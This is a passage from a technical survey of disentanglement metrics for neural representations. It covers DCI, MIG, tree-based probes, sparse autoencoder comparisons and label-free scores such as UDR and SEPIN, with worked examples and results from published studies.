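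On the variants of dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, models with higher disentanglement scores generally allowed more accurate predictions. The link was weaker on Shapes3D, which contains drawn scenes with one object, and weak or absent on other datasets such as Cars3D. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that the accuracy of boosted trees generally followed disentanglement more closely than that of logistic regression, especially when he measured disentanglement with DCI. He attributes this to the trees' "stronger axis bias", meaning that each split uses a single feature.

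This explanation fits the arithmetic of the rotated discs, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. The DCI scores in this study came from importances in gradient-boosted trees, and the same kind of model then made the predictions, which may account for some of the agreement between the scores and accuracy. Locatello and colleagues also point out that some scores may partly measure how much information the features contain, which would raise accuracy regardless of disentanglement.

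To measure the effect on the number of examples needed, they calculated efficiency as the accuracy with 100 examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. A model with accuracies of 60 and 80 per cent would have an efficiency of 0.75. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise efficiency. On Shapes3D, and to some extent on Cars3D, boosted trees were more efficient on models with higher DCI, but this pattern didn't hold across the datasets. Some models had high efficiency because they performed so badly with 10,000 examples that using only 100 made little difference.

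The result weighs against the common claim that disentangled features need fewer examples, though only for the kind of models tested. Locatello and colleagues warn that these models did not reliably produce disentangled features, so the study could compare bad features only with moderately good ones. They also mention evidence that disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning, a task that depends directly on how a representation separates the factors.

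### Why supervised scores disagree

Even when every factor is recorded, two evaluators using different scores can rank the same models differently. Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 36 different settings on each of two datasets and ranked the results with many scores. The agreement between scores was often weak, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues tested how this affects model selection. They picked the settings with the highest score for one seed, trained a model with those settings and another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The selected settings did at least as well in 81.9 per cent of trials when judged by the same score on the same dataset, but in only 62.1 per cent when judged by a different score.

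The scores disagree partly because they measure different properties. For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference between the information shared with the most informative feature and with the second most informative, divided by the factor's entropy. A large gap means that one feature is enough to capture the factor, a property called compactness. If that feature also carries a second factor, DCI's disentanglement score falls but MIG does not. The two scores gave opposite rankings to two models that looked about equally good by eye, with MIG at 0.66 and 0.33 and DCI's disentanglement at 0.77 and 0.94.

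Another cause is the table of relations between features and factors. Locatello and colleagues filled such tables with tree importances, mutual information, or the accuracy of a linear classifier that saw one feature at a time, then applied the same final formula to each. The resulting model rankings generally differed, by an amount that depended on the collection. In one model of Shapes3D, the object's colour and size appeared to be the most mixed pair of factors under tree importances, while the viewing angle and wall colour appeared the most mixed under mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula with tree importances or mutual information, ideally both.

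Scores also differ in which shapes of relation they can detect. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed two features by raising two independent factors to the 15th power. Each feature determines its factor completely, yet SAP, a score based on linear regression, was only 0.32. A tree would treat the 15th power like the factor itself.

Some scores make the opposite error and rate mixed features as disentangled. The BetaVAE score, a later version of the pair test by Higgins and colleagues, fixes one factor in each pair of pictures and trains a linear classifier to identify that factor from the changes in the features. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested it on three features, each of which copied one of two factors at random. The classifier was right 99.67 per cent of the time, although every feature was a mixture. Carbonneau and colleagues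 found a perfect score when each feature was the average of two factors, because each factor still left a recognisable pattern across two features.

The number of labels also affects how stable the scores are. In experiments by Locatello and colleagues, scores from 10,000 examples were fairly stable across repeated calculations, while scores from 100 were much less stable. However, Locatello found that on seven datasets, labels for 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and identify disentangled models.

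### Where DCI itself goes wrong

Carbonneau and colleagues tested DCI on artificial representations built with known flaws and judged the random-forest version the best all-round score. The lasso version did much worse. On pure noise with eight factors, its disentanglement and completeness were above 0.3, because the penalty set some meaningless weights to zero and left others, making the features look specialised. It also gave perfect completeness to representations with two or four identical copies of each factor, since the lasso can use one copy and ignore the rest. With eight features in total, completeness should be 0.67 for two equally used copies and 0.33 for four, and the forests gave about 0.7 and 0.4.

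Forests need careful tuning. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that an overfitted forest overstates informativeness and understates the other two scores. They also warn that tuning makes the tree-based method the slowest they tested.

The entropy formula also causes problems. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider 11 factors and 11 features, where each feature has 80 per cent of its importance on its own factor and 2 per cent on each of the other ten. The disentanglement score is only 0.6. If the remaining 20 per cent all went to a single other factor, the score would rise to 0.79, although many people would consider one strong secondary factor worse than ten weak ones. The formula measures how widely importance is spread, which is only one way to measure mixing.

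Their second example has two factors. The first feature carries one of them perfectly, and the second feature has almost no information about either. Disentanglement is 0.957, because the nearly empty feature gets very little weight. Scaling each factor's importances to add up to 1, as in the definition above, still gives about 0.96. This is a good reason not to report disentanglement alone. The probe for the second factor would predict badly, so reporting informativeness separately for each factor, as Carbonneau and colleagues recommend, would reveal the gap.

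They also object that all existing scores of this kind fall when one rotates a perfectly disentangled representation, and they would like a score that still recognises it as disentangled. Such a score would suit someone who wants to know whether a layer keeps the factors in separate directions, but a score that measures whether single features are readable should fall under rotation.

A harder limitation is that DCI can't detect when a feature mixes a recorded factor with an unrecorded one. Suppose a feature responds to both size and texture, but the collection records only size and brightness. The table has no column for texture, so the feature can score a perfect 1. Carbonneau and colleagues gave DCI perfect representations of eight factors and hid some of the factors from it. The score stayed high, as it should, but the test included no features that mixed a recorded factor with a hidden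 one. Lists of factors are always incomplete outside the laboratory, so a high disentanglement score there only shows that a feature doesn't mix the factors on the list.

### Correlated factors

The standard datasets combine the factors independently, but in ordinary data factors are often correlated, as foot length and height are. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) studied models whose training assumes independent features. If such a model had one feature for height and another for foot length, it would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they appear in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can match correlated data exactly only if its features are entangled, so training discourages the model from separating the factors.

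Their study covered 4,260 models, trained on datasets in which they had deliberately correlated one pair of factors. In one version of Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle rose together. Among the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated data, even the one with the best DCI score had two features that both mixed size and angle. One followed the line along which the two factors rise together, and the other ran across it, much like *u* and *v* in the disc example. DCI's importance table, computed from boosted trees, showed the mixing clearly, but choosing the model with the highest score did not avoid it. Träuble and colleagues report that a few labels, applied after training, were enough to realign such features.

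Correlation between factors in the evaluation data can also distort the score. Suppose a representation has a clean feature for height and none for foot length. A forest trained to predict foot length will use the height feature, the best predictor available. That feature then has high importance for both factors and a disentanglement near 0, although it responds only to height. The problem may barely show in the informativeness score, since height predicts foot length fairly well. Evaluating on data with every combination of the factors prevents this error, but requires control over how the data are generated, which is rare outside the laboratory.

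## Tree tests when only task labels or the network's own outputs exist

DCI requires a label for every factor of every input, and hardly any datasets outside the laboratory have these. Without them, an evaluator can still train trees to predict something else. The easiest target is the task label that the dataset already has. Another is a quantity that the network computes, such as its final output or the activation of one neuron, which anyone who can run the network can record for as many inputs as they like.

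The size of a tree means different things depending on which of these targets it predicts. Suppose a network classifies the shapes in the pictures of squares and circles, but it calls every large square a circle. A tree trained on the task labels must predict "square" for these pictures, and its size shows how easily one can read the true shape from single features. A tree trained on the network's outputs must predict "circle", and its size shows how easily one can read the network's decision from single features, including its mistakes.

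### Trees that recognise harmful prompts

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic research note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, grew trees on a task label: whether a prompt on a subject related to biological weapons was harmful or harmless. The trees used either raw activations from the middle of a language model or the features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from them. All classifiers learned from synthetic prompts, and the note compares them on several other collections by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

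The researchers chose a tree depth of five after trying several depths on a held-out validation set. Trees on features scored higher than trees on raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression. With logistic regression, features and raw activations scored similarly. Features did as well or slightly better on synthetic prompts when the classifier used each feature's largest value in the prompt, and raw activations were slightly ahead on a collection called "human" in a test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

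The pattern resembles the rotated-factors example, where a linear probe did equally well on both representations but a single split did much better on one. It suggests that single autoencoder features match the label more closely than single activations do. But a tree puts raw activations at a disadvantage because they come from the residual stream, whose axes have little special meaning. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, its activations vary equally in every direction, and a concept's direction has no relation to the axes. The closest axis is then typically about 84 degrees away from the concept. A single split on that axis is right about 53.5 per cent of the time, while a linear probe can be right every time. A tree of depth five applies at most five such splits to any prompt.

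Under the same assumptions, the closest of a million random directions would give an accuracy of only about 55 per cent. A large dictionary therefore wouldn't do well by chance alone, which counts in favour of the autoencoder. But the calculation assumes equal variation in every direction, so it can't replace the random-dictionary control.

The trees on features were also easy to read. A simplified tree of depth two used three features, which were active on mentions of dangerous pathogens, ways to make something airborne, and ways to keep a pathogen viable. The thresholds were all close to zero, so each rule depended only on whether a feature was active. The feature descriptions came from looking at the prompts that activated each feature, but building the tree does not require them.

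A feature can also help predict a task label only because the two happen to occur together in the data. In the logistic classifier, a feature that responded to instructions for formatting academic papers counted strongly towards "harmless". It was active in 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts in three synthetic collections, mostly in harmless prompts. Removing it made the classifier worse on several synthetic collections but had no effect on the "human" one. A tree could gain accuracy by splitting on this feature, even though the feature is unrelated to biological weapons.

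### Stronger baselines and faulty labels

The result of a comparison with raw activations depends on how well the competing method uses them. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or an athlete plays basketball. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, at the last token of each prompt. They then took autoencoders with 16,000 to one million features, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average value differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression on those.

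The baselines on raw activations were logistic regression with and without principal component analysis, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted trees and a small neural network. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the baseline with the best validation score and measured its AUC on test data. They then repeated the selection with autoencoder probes added. An autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

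The autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful advantage with very few training examples, very unequal classes or wrong training labels. Results on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B language model were similar. Logistic regression was most often the best method on raw activations, ahead of the boosted trees. The study did not train trees on autoencoder features, so it does not repeat Anthropic's tree comparison.

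It does identify the same handicap in another part of Anthropic's note. Taking the largest value over a prompt makes sense for a feature that is usually zero and has its own meaning. It makes less sense for a raw activation because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, the axes are unlikely to be special. When the autoencoder probes and the baselines both used only the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2 per cent of the tasks in the paper's sample. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probes used each feature's largest value over the prompt and the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also use a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

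These losses are weak evidence that the features are mixed, because a linear probe can undo a mixture without losing accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give only a small advantage over ordinary linear probing. Their study measures whether the features are useful for prediction, and features may be separate without being useful in that way.

The labels can also be wrong. On a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, one autoencoder feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences reached an AUC of 0.76. Some sentences that activated it were labeled "grammatical", such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13 per cent disagreement,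 so the models may have been too strict. Where the vote and the labels differed, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 features did, and that probe agreed with it considerably more often than logistic regression on raw activations did. If the vote is right, a test on the original labels counts some of the feature's correct classifications as errors.

Other features scored well for the wrong reason. One that responded mostly to punctuation separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because more of the AI texts ended in a full stop. Another tracked text length and reached an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic tasks, so a single split on it would seem to detect any of the topics very well. Growing a tree for each topic would expose the error, because a feature that detected one topic should not detect the other two equally well.

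Labels collected under narrow conditions can also hide how specific a feature is. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 and the feature was inactive on the French phrase. By contrast, the feature classifier of Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reached 0.96 on prompts translated into several languages and encodings, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. Transfer between languages seems to depend on the feature and the task, and labels collected in a single language can't test for it.

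### Counting splits layer by layer

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, grew a tree for every layer of an image classifier instead of comparing two representations of one layer. Their main network had ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and was trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. For each image and layer, they recorded only whether each neuron was on (output above zero) or off. They labelled each distinct on-off pattern with the most common digit among its images, then grew a tree on these patterns with no depth limit. The table shows averages over three seeds.

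| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns | Splits in the tree | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 6 | 342 | 10 | 97.8% |
| 7 to 10 | 138 to 196 | 9 | 97.8–97.9% |

A tree that separates ten digits needs at least ten leaves and therefore at least nine splits, so the trees from the seventh layer onwards are as small as possible. The first layer's tree reuses the same 100 neurons in thousands of splits and is still the least accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the first layer needed more than 8,000 splits, and the deeper layers again needed fewer splits than they had neurons.

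The shrinking trees show that the digit becomes easier to read from a few neurons, which is what the network's training aims for, but they don't show that each neuron comes to represent one thing. For example, one layer could separate four classes with four neurons, each on for a single class. Another could use two neurons, with A on for classes 1 and 2 and B on for classes 1 and 3. A tree needs exactly three splits for either layer, even though A and B each respond to two classes. In the last layer of Mouton and Davel's example, one neuron was on only for zeros, while several others were on for a mixture of digits.

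A layer could also discard the slant of the handwriting, or mix it with the thickness of the strokes, and still need nine splits.

Tree size also depends on how the evaluator treats unusual pictures. When Mouton and Davel removed patterns that fewer than 100 pictures shared, the tree for the fourth layer shrank from 33 splits to nine, and its accuracy on new pictures fell from 97.8 to 94.8 per cent. The same rule left no patterns in the first two layers. Evaluators therefore need to report the accuracy and the removal threshold along with the number of splits.

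Their networks classified every training image correctly, so the task labels and the networks' outputs were identical on the data used to grow the trees. In other settings, the two differ or no task labels exist.

### One tree per neuron in robot controllers

When a robot controller learns from a reward, such as the distance it has run, nobody knows in advance which behaviours it will develop. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which also appeared as *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, uses the neurons themselves to find substitutes for factors. Its trees predict a neuron's response from physical quantities, such as a joint's angle, which is the opposite direction from DCI's trees.

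1. Run the trained controller in a simulator. At every time step, record the state of the world and the response of each neuron in one layer.
2. For each neuron, grow a tree that predicts its response from the state. The trees have a depth of at most three, and each leaf covers at least 10 per cent of the data.
3. List every route from the top of the tree to a leaf. Such a route, called a decision path, is a set of conditions that hold together. One path for a neuron in a pendulum controller was "angle at most −1.27 and angular velocity at most 4.80".
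4. Pool the paths of all neurons and treat each path as a factor.
5. Train a second classifier to infer the path from the neuron's response alone, because a robot outside the simulator may not know the exact state of the world.

Wang and colleagues calculate five scores from the paths.

*Response variance* measures how much a neuron's response, scaled to its range, varies between time steps that follow the same path through the tree. Scaled responses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.0025, while 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.16. A low value means the path describes the response well, but the neuron may still carry more than one factor. For example, suppose a neuron has four fixed levels, one for each combination of high or low angle and high or low velocity. A tree of depth two then gives four paths with zero variance, although the neuron mixes angle and velocity.

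The *mutual information gap* is the MIG score with paths in place of factors. Paths from different trees often overlap, so the next-best neuron may seem informative about a path only because its own path is similar. The method corrects for this by subtracting the information the two paths share from the next-best neuron's information. For example, suppose a path has an entropy of 1 bit, the best neuron carries 0.8 bits about it and the next-best carries 0.5. The ordinary gap is 0.3. If the two neurons' paths share 0.4 bits, only 0.1 bits of the next-best neuron's information count, and the gap becomes 0.7. The 0.1 is a lower bound, so the correction tends to make the gap too large.

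*Modularity* compares the information a neuron carries about its best path with the information it carries about the others. It squares the corrected information about each other path, adds up the squares, divides the sum by the squared information about the best path and by the number of other paths, and subtracts the result from 1. With 20 paths, a neuron that carries 0.8 bits about its best path, 0.4 bits about each of three others and nothing about the rest scores 1 − 0.48/12.16 = 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the neuron responds to four paths.

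*Path accuracy* is the share of conditions in the inferred path that hold in the actual state. *Logic conflict* measures how often the paths inferred from different neurons contradict each other, for example when one requires a quantity to be at most 3 and another requires it to be at least 4.

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of network on balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged robot run, and steering a car from camera pictures. One was an ordinary fully connected network. GRU and LSTM are standard networks with a memory, and ODE-RNN and CfC have an internal state that changes continuously over time. The neural circuit policy (NCP) also works in continuous time and has few connections between neurons. The table gives averages over five seeds for the running robot. Higher values are better for the gap, modularity and path accuracy, and lower values are better for the other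 two measures.

| Network | Response variance | Information gap | Modularity | Path accuracy | Logic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.019 | 0.18 | 0.962 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| GRU | 0.026 | 0.18 | 0.971 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0.960 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.970 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| CfC | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.963 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| NCP | 0.011 | 0.22 | 0.979 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

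The NCP also had the largest information gap on the other tasks, with 0.37 on the pendulum (next-best 0.31) and 0.39 on driving (next-best 0.20). But the ranking changed with the tree settings. When each leaf had to cover at least 20 per cent of the pendulum data, the fully connected network had the largest gap, 0.38, and the NCP had 0.34. Two of the five researchers, Hasani and Rus, had helped develop this kind of network, so an independent replication would be useful.

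Path accuracy is the most discouraging result. On the pendulum it ranged from 0.24 to 0.47, so even for the best network, more than half of the conditions inferred from a neuron's response were false. Logic conflict, in contrast, can make a network look more disentangled than it is. The CfC network had the lowest conflict on the pendulum, 0.16, because its neurons had learned much the same rules. In one run, one neuron's tree split the angle at −0.03 and another's split it at −0.05. Neurons that duplicate each other rarely disagree, but a test of disentanglement should detect that redundancy.

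A deeper problem is that the factors come from the network under evaluation. Each architecture gets its own list of paths, so the scores measure the networks against different standards. If a neuron mixes angle and velocity, its tree produces paths that combine the two, and the mixture becomes a factor. People also choose the list of physical quantities, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture everything a controller has learned. In a robot simulator, engineers know which quantities matter, so the list is a modest form of expert knowledge. It is much harder to say what the list should contain for a language model.

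Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores relate to human understanding by comparing them with the number and length of the paths, because earlier research had found that shorter explanations are easier for people to use. The information gap agreed best with these measures, and its rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 depending on the task and the measure. This support is indirect, since the paths determine both the scores and the measures. In a small experiment, ten people saw the camera picture and the rules inferred from the neurons and chose which of two steering angles the controller would use. They were right 64.8 per cent of the time with rules from the NCP and 60.3 per cent with rules from other networks. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the rules helped a little, but the difference between the networks is smaller than the spread in either result.

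They tested more directly what the network uses by removing each of the eight neurons from an NCP driving controller in turn and measuring what share of the track the car covered without crashing. Removing any one of five neurons cut this to between 3 and 29 per cent, while removing any one of the other three left it at 97 per cent or more. Two of those three mainly tracked the car's speed, and the third had no tree because its response did not depend enough on any recorded quantity. The two speed neurons have a clear meaning and their trees describe them well, but removing either one hardly affected the car's ability to stay in its lane.

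### Fidelity to the network is a different property

Trees can also summarise how a whole network reaches its answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did this in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* for convolutional networks, which are image networks that apply the same small detectors, called filters, at every position in a picture. To make the filters separate, they first replaced the top convolutional layer, added another, and trained the network with an extra loss that pushes each filter to respond at a single place in a picture, such as a bird's head, or not at all. This training needs no labels for the parts, and people named the filters afterwards.

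Zhang and colleagues built the tree later. For each picture of the target category, they calculated how strongly each filter influenced the network's score for that category. The score is then approximately a weighted sum, Σ *g*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*, where *x*ᵢ is the strength of filter *i* and *g*ᵢ is its weight for this picture. Every picture starts as its own leaf with its own weights. The method repeatedly merges groups of pictures with similar weights and gives each merged group one set of shared weights that uses only some of the filters. The nodes hold these weights instead of rules of the form "is this feature at most *t*?". Nodes near the top describe common reasons for a prediction, and nodes near the bottom describe individual pictures.

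Zhang and colleagues measured the tree's *fidelity*, or how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour. For the VGG-16 network and a set of bird photographs, the level just below the top had five nodes on average. Its filter contributions overlapped with the network's by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rose to 0.37 at the hundredth level and 1.00 at the leaves. The network classified 96.5 per cent of the pictures correctly and the five-node level 91.5 per cent. The leaves classified only 85.3 per cent correctly, even though they described the network's reasons for each bird picture exactly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method looks for reasons shared by bird pictures and ignores other pictures.

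None of these numbers measures whether the filters are separate. Leaves built from rotated filters, with weights rotated to match, would reproduce the scores just as well. Only the step that selects a few filters depends on the choice of axes. In this study, the extra training loss separates the filters, but Zhang and colleagues say it does so only roughly, because a filter may still respond to unrelated things in difficult pictures.

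An axis-aligned tree can also have high fidelity on mixed features. If a network's answer depends on a sum of factors, as the label *a* + *b* > 0 did in the rotation example, the representation with the highest fidelity is the one that mixes them. Networks compute such combinations in their last layers. In the extreme case, a feature equal to the network's final score for "kitchen" reproduces its yes-or-no answers with one split, even if many objects contribute to that score.

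## Scores computed without any labels

A tree test needs something to predict, such as a recorded factor, a task label or an output of the network. Some scores need no target and use only the inputs and the features. Those that take the least computation are by-products of training, such as the reconstruction loss.

Another by-product is *total correlation*, which measures how far a list of features is from being independent. It compares how often each combination of feature values occurs with how often it would occur if the features were independent. Independent features have a total correlation of zero, and several variants of the variational autoencoder include a penalty that reduces it. A value of zero can be misleading, because the grey discs give zero both for size and brightness and for the rotated features *u* and *v*.

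Locatello and colleagues tested whether scores computed without labels help identify good models. They compared the reconstruction loss, the total correlation and other parts of the training objective with supervised disentanglement scores. Some correlated with disentanglement on some datasets, but none did so consistently. For each image, a variational autoencoder gives every feature an average value and adds noise to it. The study also found that training penalties meant to make features independent made the noisy values nearly independent, but the averages, which people normally use as the features, often remained correlated.

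### Agreement between training runs

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) score a model by how closely its features match those of other models trained in the same way. The method assumes that disentangled models resemble each other, while entangled models differ in how they are entangled.

The premise comes from a 2019 theory of variational autoencoders by Rolinek and colleagues. According to this theory, training pushes the features to have perpendicular effects on the picture, and it separates factors by how much they change the picture. Moving a shape usually alters more pixels than resizing it, so every run should give position and size their own features, though the order and sign of the features may differ.

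The method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps.

1. Train several models for each setting, such as each penalty strength, and change only the seed.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting.
3. For each pair, fill in a table *R* of similarities between every feature of one model and every feature of the other, and condense it into one number.
4. Give each model the median of its numbers.

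The similarities between two models' features are the absolute weights of a lasso that predicts each feature of one model from all the features of the other. A simpler version uses rank correlations. For each row and column of the similarity matrix, the method squares the largest entry and divides the result by the sum of that row or column. The score for the pair of models is the average of these values over all informative features, meaning those whose distribution for individual pictures differs noticeably from a standard normal distribution.

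Suppose two models of the discs both find size and brightness. Each row and column of *R* contains one 1 and one 0, so the score is 1. If one model finds *u* and *v* instead, every entry is 0.71 and the score is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35. Two entangled models can score higher if their rotations happen to be close. The average score over random rotations is about 0.66 with two features but only about 0.15 with ten, so UDR distinguishes entangled from disentangled models better when they have more features.

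Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, spanning six variants of the variational autoencoder, six settings, 50 seeds and three datasets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the average rank correlation between UDR and four supervised scores was 0.54, rising to 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. UDR correlated with the supervised scores almost as strongly as those scores did with each other (0.67 on average), but this is a modest standard because supervised scores often disagree. UDR's correlation with one supervised score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 30 or more.

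UDR rankings also predicted how useful the features were. Their rank correlation with the fairness of a classifier trained on the features was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the supervised scores. Their correlation with the number of steps a simulated agent needed to learn a task was 0.56. Cars3D lacks labels for some factors, so Duan and colleagues had to judge the models there by looking at pictures. They judged a highly ranked model disentangled and a low-ranked one entangled.

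UDR has an advantage over supervised scores when the same property can be described in more than one way. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. Supervised scores are lower for a model that uses a different description from the labels, but a model can score well on UDR with either description, as long as the training runs agree.

For the same reason, if training from every seed produces the same mixed features, such as those that Träuble and colleagues found for correlated factors, *R* contains only ones and zeros, and the mixture scores 1. Agreement is evidence that training consistently leads to one solution, but by the impossibility theorem, that solution may not be the right one.

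Duan and colleagues list further weaknesses of UDR. A model that represents only some of the factors often scores higher than one that represents them all, since fewer features are easier to keep apart. Two models that each have only one feature, for horizontal position, would score a perfect 1. UDR also cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because a model's score depends on the models it is compared with.

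### Sparse autoencoders that behave alike but differ inside

The same idea applies to sparse autoencoder dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on the activations of three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens and a fixed number of training steps. They compared each smaller run with the 500-million-token run of the same design.

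The comparison pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. If a feature has the same partner in both pairings, it has a counterpart. If both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7, it counts as shared. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | Tokens | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
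|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The dictionaries differed much less on standard evaluations. Reconstructions from the 5-million-token runs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as those from the full run, and single features from either predicted known concepts about equally well. Smaller runs often did better on absorption. So two dictionaries can perform similarly on these tests even when less than a third of their features match closely.

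Finding a feature's counterpart in another run is weak evidence that the two features have the same meaning. In one pair with a medium similarity (between 0.4 and 0.6), a language model described the feature from the small run as medical words, particularly about cancer, and its counterpart as mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

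The 0.7 threshold allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so in the plane of the discs, *u* would pass as a match for size. The threshold is much stricter in a language model's activation space, where random directions are almost never that close.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the seed. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched features have the same position in both lists, which suggests that the runs began from the same random values. Runs with different seeds may agree less. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces those features span are nevertheless similar, even across language models.

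Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both findings. The features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small subspaces that reappear in every run. This resembles the disc example, where every run might find the plane of size and brightness but represent it with different axes.

More data may not remove this kind of ambiguity. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries of a smaller and a larger run converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features and that training reaches one of them.

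Features can agree perfectly between runs without being separate. Absorption lowers the training loss, so every run may learn the same feature for words beginning with S that stays inactive on "short". Runs would also match almost perfectly if they started from the same parameter values and barely changed them during training.

### Information that only one feature carries

One can also score a single trained model without comparing it with others. Do and Tran measure how much information about the input would be lost if one feature were removed:

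*I*(*x*, *z*ᵢ | *z*≠ᵢ) = *I*(*x*, *z*) − *I*(*x*, *z*≠ᵢ)

Here *z* is the full list of features and *z*≠ᵢ is the list without feature *i*. The value is low for noise, which carries no information about the input, and for a feature whose information the others already contain.

Identifying one of the 18 equally common pictures of squares and circles takes 4.17 bits. In the disentangled list, removing shape loses 1 bit, and removing size or position loses 1.58 bits. In the mixed list, M2 and M3 together identify ten of the pictures exactly and leave two candidates for each of the other eight. Removing M1 therefore loses only 8/18 = 0.44 bits, and removing M2 or M3 instead loses the same amount. Informativeness alone ranked M1 above the clean shape feature, but this score ranks M1 below it.

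Do and Tran warn against scoring a whole model by averaging over all its features. Suppose two models each have five good features that uniquely carry 2 bits each, but one also has five noisy features and the other has fifteen. The plain averages are 1 and 0.5, although both models separate the information equally well. SEPIN@*k* averages only the *k* highest values, and WSEPIN weights each feature by its informativeness. Both give 2 for both models.

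Do and Tran also explain why measuring independence alone is not enough. Two features of pure noise are perfectly independent, so they would score higher than two useful features that overlap slightly.

In 2025, Hu and colleagues used SEPIN@*k* to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had a non-negative final layer, using photographs from ImageNet. The average score over the ten best features was 0.0103 for the ordinary network and 0.0212 for the non-negative one. Over the best hundred, the averages were 0.0060 and 0.0130. The ratio was close to two at most values of *k*, so the result depends little on how many features one counts. However, it also depends on the estimator. Hu and colleagues used InfoNCE, which estimates information from how well a model can match features to the right picture among many wrong ones, and which gives only a lower bound.

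The low values are unsurprising because ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, and any 2,047 of them are almost always enough to identify a photograph. Removing one feature should therefore lose almost no information. The small score that remains depends heavily on how the estimator handles small differences between activations. This makes SEPIN hard to use on wide layers and even harder to use on sparse autoencoders with tens of thousands of features.

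SEPIN relies on the assumption that the right features are the ones that do not overlap. This fails for the rotated disc features *u* and *v*, which have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. Removing *u* loses as much information as removing size, so SEPIN gives both lists the same value. The score can also be too low for good features. If a list contains two copies of a clean shape feature, each copy scores zero. A sine and a cosine that together represent an angle also score low, because each determines the other except for its sign.

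### Similarity of the inputs that activate a feature

Another group of scores measures how much the inputs that activate a feature resemble one another, rather than measuring overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) does this for images with its Monosemanticity Score. The score needs an outside encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity *s* of two images is the cosine similarity of their lists.

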